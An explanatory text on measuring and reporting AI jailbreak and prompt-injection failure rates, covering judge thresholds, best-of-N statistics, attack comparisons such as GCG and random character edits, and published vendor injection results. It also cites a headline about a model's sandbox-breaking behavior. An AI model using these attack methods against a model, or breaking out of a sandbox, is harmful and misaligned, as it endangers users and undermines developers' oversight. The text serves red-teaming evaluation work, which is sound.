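Vega and colleagues labelled 1,220 sets of 25 replies by hand to set their thresholds for the share of flagged replies, marking whether at least one reply in each set complied with the request. For each type of augmentation, they chose the threshold with the lowest average of the false positive rate (the share of requests with no compliant reply that the test counts as broken) and the false negative rate (the share of requests with a compliant reply that it counts as unbroken).

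| Type of edit | Flags required in 25 | Wrongly counted as broken, one flag enough | The same, with threshold | Wrongly counted as unbroken, one flag enough | The same, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace characters | 3 | 19.7% | 4.9% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Add characters | 2 | 15.6% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Delete characters | 2 | 17.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The thresholds removed about 40% to 75% of the requests wrongly counted as broken, but the test then missed 8% to 10% of the requests that were really broken. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured the errors using the same labels.

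Raising the threshold from one failure to three has the largest proportional effect on requests that rarely fail. If a request fails on 5% of attempts and the judge makes no errors, there is a 72% chance of at least one failure in 25 attempts, but only a 13% chance of three or more. For a request that fails on 1% of attempts, those chances are 22% and 0.2%.

The next table compares remedies over 100 attempts, using the judge from the start of this section. It assumes that false flags are random and that human reviewers make no mistakes.

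| Rule for counting a request as broken | Never fails | Fails on 0.1% of attempts | Fails on 1% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of at least one failure | 0% | 10% | 63% |
| At least one flag | 39% | 45% | 75% |
| At least two flags | 9% | 12% | 41% |
| At least three flags | 1% | 2% | 16% |
| At least one flag that a person confirms | 0% | 9% | 60% |

If a request needs two flags to count as broken, the figure for requests that fail on 0.1% of attempts looks about right, but only because false flags replace most of the real failures that the rule misses. Requiring three flags nearly eliminates false results but also misses most of the rare failures. The right threshold also depends on the number of attempts. In 1,000 attempts, a request that never fails has an 88% chance of collecting at least three false flags. Requiring 11 flags would reduce the chance of a false result to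 about 1%, but a request that fails on 0.1% of attempts would then count as broken only about 4% of the time, although it has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

If false flags cluster on certain requests, thresholds protect less than the table suggests. The false-positive rate on the hardest requests in Biroli's run was 1.4%. At that rate, a request that never produces a real failure has a 17% chance of being flagged at least three times in 100 attempts.

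Requiring two judges to agree also discards many correct flags. In Biroli's audit, it raised the precision of the flags to 88% but kept only about 15% of the harmful replies that at least one judge had caught. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. They both wrongly flagged the same 640 or so replies, roughly seven times as many as if their errors had been independent. A run of this length therefore still averages more than one false joint flag per request.

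Larger panels of judges have the same weakness, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which almost all the judges agreed but were usually wrong. Another option is to keep only the requests that are judged most reliably. Keeping 41 of the 100 requests this way raised average accuracy to 70%, but a test limited to them could miss harms that are harder to recognise.

Human review of flags loses the fewest rare failures, because one confirmed reply is enough to establish a failure. In the running example, 10,000 attempts produce about 300 flags, which one person could read in a day. In Biroli's run, the main judge flagged about 174,000 replies. A tester who only needs the N-attempt rate can stop reviewing each request's flags at the first confirmed failure, provided the full budget of attempts was run. Someone must still read every flag for requests with no real failures.

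Reviewing flagged replies cannot reveal the failures that the judge missed, so people also need to read a random sample of unflagged replies. Suppose they read 300 of the 9,700 unflagged replies in the running example and find no failures. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate among unflagged replies is then about 1%, or 97 missed failures. If people have confirmed 251 of the flags, this bound implies that the judge caught at least 72% of all failures. Showing that it caught at least 90% would take a sample of roughly 1,000 unflagged replies with no failures.

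## Comparing and reporting failure rates

A published failure rate is an estimate of some underlying probability. Two equally safe models can have different rates simply because their tests estimate different probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that four things determine what a rate estimates:

- the requests, or more exactly the population they represent
- the conditions, such as the model's settings, the active safeguards and what the attacker may do
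- the success criterion, meaning which replies count as failures
- the aggregation, meaning how the verdicts on many attempts become one number.

Comparing two failure rates supports a conclusion about safety only if the probabilities they estimate are defined similarly enough to compare, and if each test measures its own probability accurately. Confidence intervals don't ensure either condition, because they cover only sampling error. Chouldechova and colleagues give a medical analogy: nobody would rank two treatments by comparing two-year survival under one with three-year survival under the other.

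### A best-of-392 rate beside a single attempt

The main example is an earlier paper on two ways of making Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model, answer harmful requests. Generation exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to build a suffix that makes refusal less likely. The paper reported success rates of 89% for generation exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that generation exploitation was more effective.

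Chouldechova and colleagues found that the earlier team had counted successes differently for the two attacks. For generation exploitation, the team collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. One classifier picked the most harmful-looking reply, and another decided whether it counted as a success. For GCG, the team improved the suffix over 500 steps but collected only one reply to the final version. The 89% for generation exploitation is therefore close to a 392-attempt rate, while the 31% for GCG is a single-attempt rate. If a model gives a harmful reply to a request 1% of the time, it has a 98% chance of giving at least one in 392 replies.

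These figures don't show which method is better. In the resampling test by Chouldechova and colleagues described earlier, which used the same 100 requests, the single-reply failure rate was mostly near 20%, below GCG's 31%. GCG might have had the higher failure rate if each method had made one attempt, although the two figures come from different teams. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using suffixes from its 500 steps.

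Readers can sometimes compare failure rates from two tests that used different numbers of independent random attempts per request. If both testers publish the number of failures for each request, readers can calculate both rates for the same number of attempts, up to the smaller of the two numbers used. If the tests differ in their requests, safeguards or judges, a comparison usually requires a new test.

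Papers can use the same name for different measures. In one paper, "Top-1" means the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeded. In another, it means the success rate of the single best variant. If an attack has two variants and each works on a different half of the requests, the rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

### Requests and judges that distort a comparison

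One large comparison of attack methods used 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of major AI companies. When each request was sent once, unaltered, the models failed on 31% to 52% of them, and on up to 94% in some categories. These rates are poor evidence of danger because Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

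Several of the requests about political activities asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without asking it to do so. A "yes" to such a question is at best weak evidence of what the model would do. Including these requests raises the failure rate and makes a model that refuses harmless questions look safer.

Failure rates for different categories of harm can be hard to compare because the requests may differ in severity. If a model fails on 30% of requests about hate speech and 10% of those about fraud, the hate speech requests may have been milder. The comparison is sound if both sets are random samples of what users send, because the rates then reflect how often the model fails in each category in actual use.

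The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Feng and colleagues found that on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes that defeat refusals, led random edits at first but had fallen behind by the 15th attempt. The table shows results at larger budgets, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

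| Method | GPT-4.1-mini, 200 attempts | GPT-4.1-mini, 1,000 attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 83.3% | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| ADV-LLM | 66.9% | 75.2% | 100% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, ADV-LLM was still ahead after 1,000 attempts, perhaps because its developers had trained it on a closely related Llama model. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the target model as well as the number of attempts.

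The same can happen when a tester compares two models. In the next table, model A is the one from the running example, which fails on 3% of attempts, with the failures clustered on some requests. Model B fails on exactly 1% of attempts at every request.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 50 | 43% | 39% |
| 100 | 52% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 75% | more than 99.9% |

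The curves cross at about 60 attempts. Model B is safer if many people each try once, but model A is safer if a few people each try hundreds of times. If a tester publishes failure rates for only one number of attempts, the choice of that number determines which model looks safer.

A single point also doesn't show how failures are spread across requests. A failure rate of 43% after 50 attempts fits model A, but it also fits a model that fails on 1.1% of attempts at every request. After 1,000 attempts, the second model would have failed on practically every request, compared with 75% for model A.

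### How developers and government testers report repeated attempts

The published figures in this part come from tests of prompt injection, not random edits. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Both kinds of test involve the same choices about how to report repeated attempts.

An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks' average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of working each time, almost all of them would have worked within 25 attempts, so some must have been much less likely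 to work than others.

CAISI also broke the average down by task, because the tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. It gave no intervals, and five tasks are too few to support a general rate. In another of its experiments, the success rate rose from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest attack written for this model. Rates measured with existing attacks can therefore badly understate the risk from new ones.

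Results for Anthropic's models have been published for several attempt counts since at least November 2025. The table draws on The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Published | Model | Test | Attacker's success rate |
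|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a computer's graphical interface | 17.8% at 1, 78.6% at 200 (57.1% at 200 with safeguards) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 0.2% at 1, 2.0% at 15 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Enlarged IPI benchmark | 0.4% at 1, 3.6% at 10, 4.8% at 15 |
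| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Enlarged IPI benchmark | 0.1% at 1, 0.7% at 10, 1.0% at 15 |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. Opus 5's 15-attempt rate more than doubled between July and September, but over the same period the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also started running it with classifiers that can pass a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5's rate rose by a similar factor, from 2.8% in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* to 6.5% in September, which suggests the test became harder.

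Comparisons within the September results are safer. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0%, against 4.8% for Opus 5, is good evidence of an improvement on this set of attacks. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%. Comparing it with the Claude models is less exact, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection, while Anthropic understood that the other models ran on public services that may have had such protections.

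Anthropic also published both the attack success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one success. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without probes (classifiers that check for hidden instructions before the model acts on them). Both models ran with extended thinking.

| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios, probes |
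|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, older attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5, older attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, newer attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, newer attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

With the newer attacker, the probes cut Fable 5.1's per-attempt rate by more than three quarters, but they fully protected only two more scenarios. They would slow a persistent attacker but not often stop one. Gray Swan had trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios, so these rates don't estimate how the models would do on new scenarios.

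The label "Fable 5.1" is also misleading here, because Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the test with the older attacker and no probes. Of the attacks that Opus 4.8 answered, 9.77% succeeded. Fable 5.1 itself answered the 369 requests that the classifiers let through, and none of those attacks succeeded. Those requests may have contained weaker attacks, so the zero is not a fair estimate of the model's own robustness either.

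The mix of models can change with each release. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. With fewer blocks, older models answer fewer requests, so the September rates may not apply to the newer product even if the two Fable models are equally robust.

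In the computer-use test, Fable 5.1 failed on two of 2,800 attempts, in two different scenarios, and Opus 5 failed on five, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower failure rate per attempt but the higher one per scenario. Anthropic correctly treats the difference between the per-attempt rates as noise, since there were so few failures.

Readers also need to know which safeguards were on. In July, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but The Decoder points out that Auto Mode, which scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions, was on. Without it, the success rate was 3.7%. The zero applies to people who use a product with Auto Mode on, while the 3.7% is the relevant figure for a company that builds its own agent on the bare model. Even with Auto Mode, the 95% upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios is 2.3%, assuming the 129 were a random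 sample.

Anthropic gives margins of error for its tests with single harmful messages, but not in its prompt injection tables. Some of the margins have the small-sample problem described earlier. Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 harmful election requests, plus or minus 0.66 points, a range that extends above 100%. The figures match one failure in 300, for which the Wilson interval on the failure rate is 0.06% to 1.9%. The same table lists models with no failures as 100% with no margin, although zero failures in 300 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

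OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a single rate for each model doesn't show how likely either is to comply after repeated attempts.

### A model report for the running example

The table shows what a full report of the running example could contain. The calculations behind the main rates appear in earlier sections, and the other details are invented.

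| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model X, version of 1 October 2026, tested on 12–14 October through the developer's programming interface, with no system prompt or filters; model X wrote every reply |
| Source of requests | 200 drawn at random from 900 that two reviewers agreed would break the developer's policy if answered |
| Success criterion | A reply fails if it gives real help with the original request |
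| Augmentations | Random replacement, addition or deletion of characters at uniformly random positions, affecting 5% of each request's length; program published, random seeds held by an outside auditor |
| Temperature | 1 |
| Attempts | 50 augmentations of each request, one reply to each, 10,000 in total |
| Stopping rule | All 50 attempts at every request, whatever the results |
| Judge audit | A classifier flagged 348 replies; people read all of them and confirmed 300 failures; they also read 1,000 of the 9,652 unflagged replies at random and found 3 failures |
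| Per-attempt failure rate | 3.0% (95% interval clustered by request, 2.2% to 3.8%) |
| N-attempt failure rate | 20% at 10 attempts (16% to 24%), 43% at 50 (36% to 50%) |
| Spread across requests | No failures on 114 requests, one on 30, two to five on 39, six or more on 17 |
| Plain resampling | Same requests unaltered, 50 replies to each: 1.2% of attempts failed (0.7% to 1.7%), and 18% of requests failed at least once (13% to 24%) |
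| Harmless controls | 200 harmless requests on the same subjects, 10 attempts at each: model answered 97% unaltered and 95% with the same kind of edits |
| Forecast, not measured | 66% to 88% of requests would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, depending on the statistical model |

The 3.0% failure rate counts only failures that people confirmed. The three failures in the sample of unflagged replies suggest that the judge missed about 29 in total (95% interval 10 to 85), so the true rate is probably nearer 3.3%. About half of all failures came from the 17 requests with six or more failures each, which a developer would want to look at first. The edits more than doubled the per-attempt failure rate compared with plain resampling, but made the model only slightly less useful on the harmless controls.

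If the report compares two models, it needs to give the difference between their failure rates as well as the rates themselves. Miller recommends reporting that difference with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores. He also recommends giving the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Here that would mean reporting 200 requests next to 10,000 attempts, so that readers don't treat the attempts as independent.

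Most people will read one or two sentences, not the table. "Model X has a 3% failure rate" could become:

> In October 2026, model X received 50 lightly misspelled copies of each of 200 requests that break its developer's policy. It ran at temperature 1 with no filters. It gave real help on 3.0% of the 10,000 copies (95% interval 2.2% to 3.8%), and on at least one copy of 43% of the requests (36% to 50%).

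Another tester can check this statement by repeating the test at the same size. With 200 new requests from the same pool, the per-attempt rate should be within about 1.1 percentage points of 3.0% in 19 repeats out of 20. With the same 200 requests and new edits, it should be within about 0.4 points. A larger difference would suggest that the model, the safeguards or the judging had changed. A tester given only the 3% figure couldn't make this check, because they wouldn't know what to repeat.

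### Publishing counts without the successful inputs

A tester can publish everything in that table without publishing any text that made the model fail. The number of attempts and failures for each request is enough to calculate the clustered interval and the N-attempt curve up to 50 attempts, and to apply the forecasting method of Feng and colleagues. If each request keeps the same anonymous label across tests, outsiders can also make paired comparisons between models.

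Withholding the failing texts hinders attackers mainly on requests that rarely fail, because anyone can generate random misspellings and try them. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a text that had failed once failed again on about 29% of new replies. If the same held for model X, a published text would save an attacker about 30 attempts on a request that fails 3% of the time, but about 1,000 on one that fails 0.1% of the time. Withholding the texts also stops developers from training on those exact texts. Such training would make later results on them look better than the model's general behaviour.

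The case for openness is that readers can't tell from counts alone whether a test was any good. They can't find duplicate replies or a judge's mistakes, or apply a stricter definition of failure. Chouldechova and colleagues needed the earlier team's published requests to show that many of the "harmful" ones were harmless. They also had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

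A reasonable compromise is to publish the counts, the program that makes the edits and any requests that are already public, and to give the full logs to the developer and an independent auditor. The developer needs the failing texts to investigate them, and the auditor can check the requests and verdicts. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.

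The random seeds should stay with the auditor, because anyone who has the requests, the program and the seeds can regenerate every augmented text. If the tester has also published which attempts made the model's safety behaviour fail, readers can identify the exact inputs that worked. Even with only the failure counts, an attacker could regenerate all 50 copies of a request that produced one failure and try each of them.
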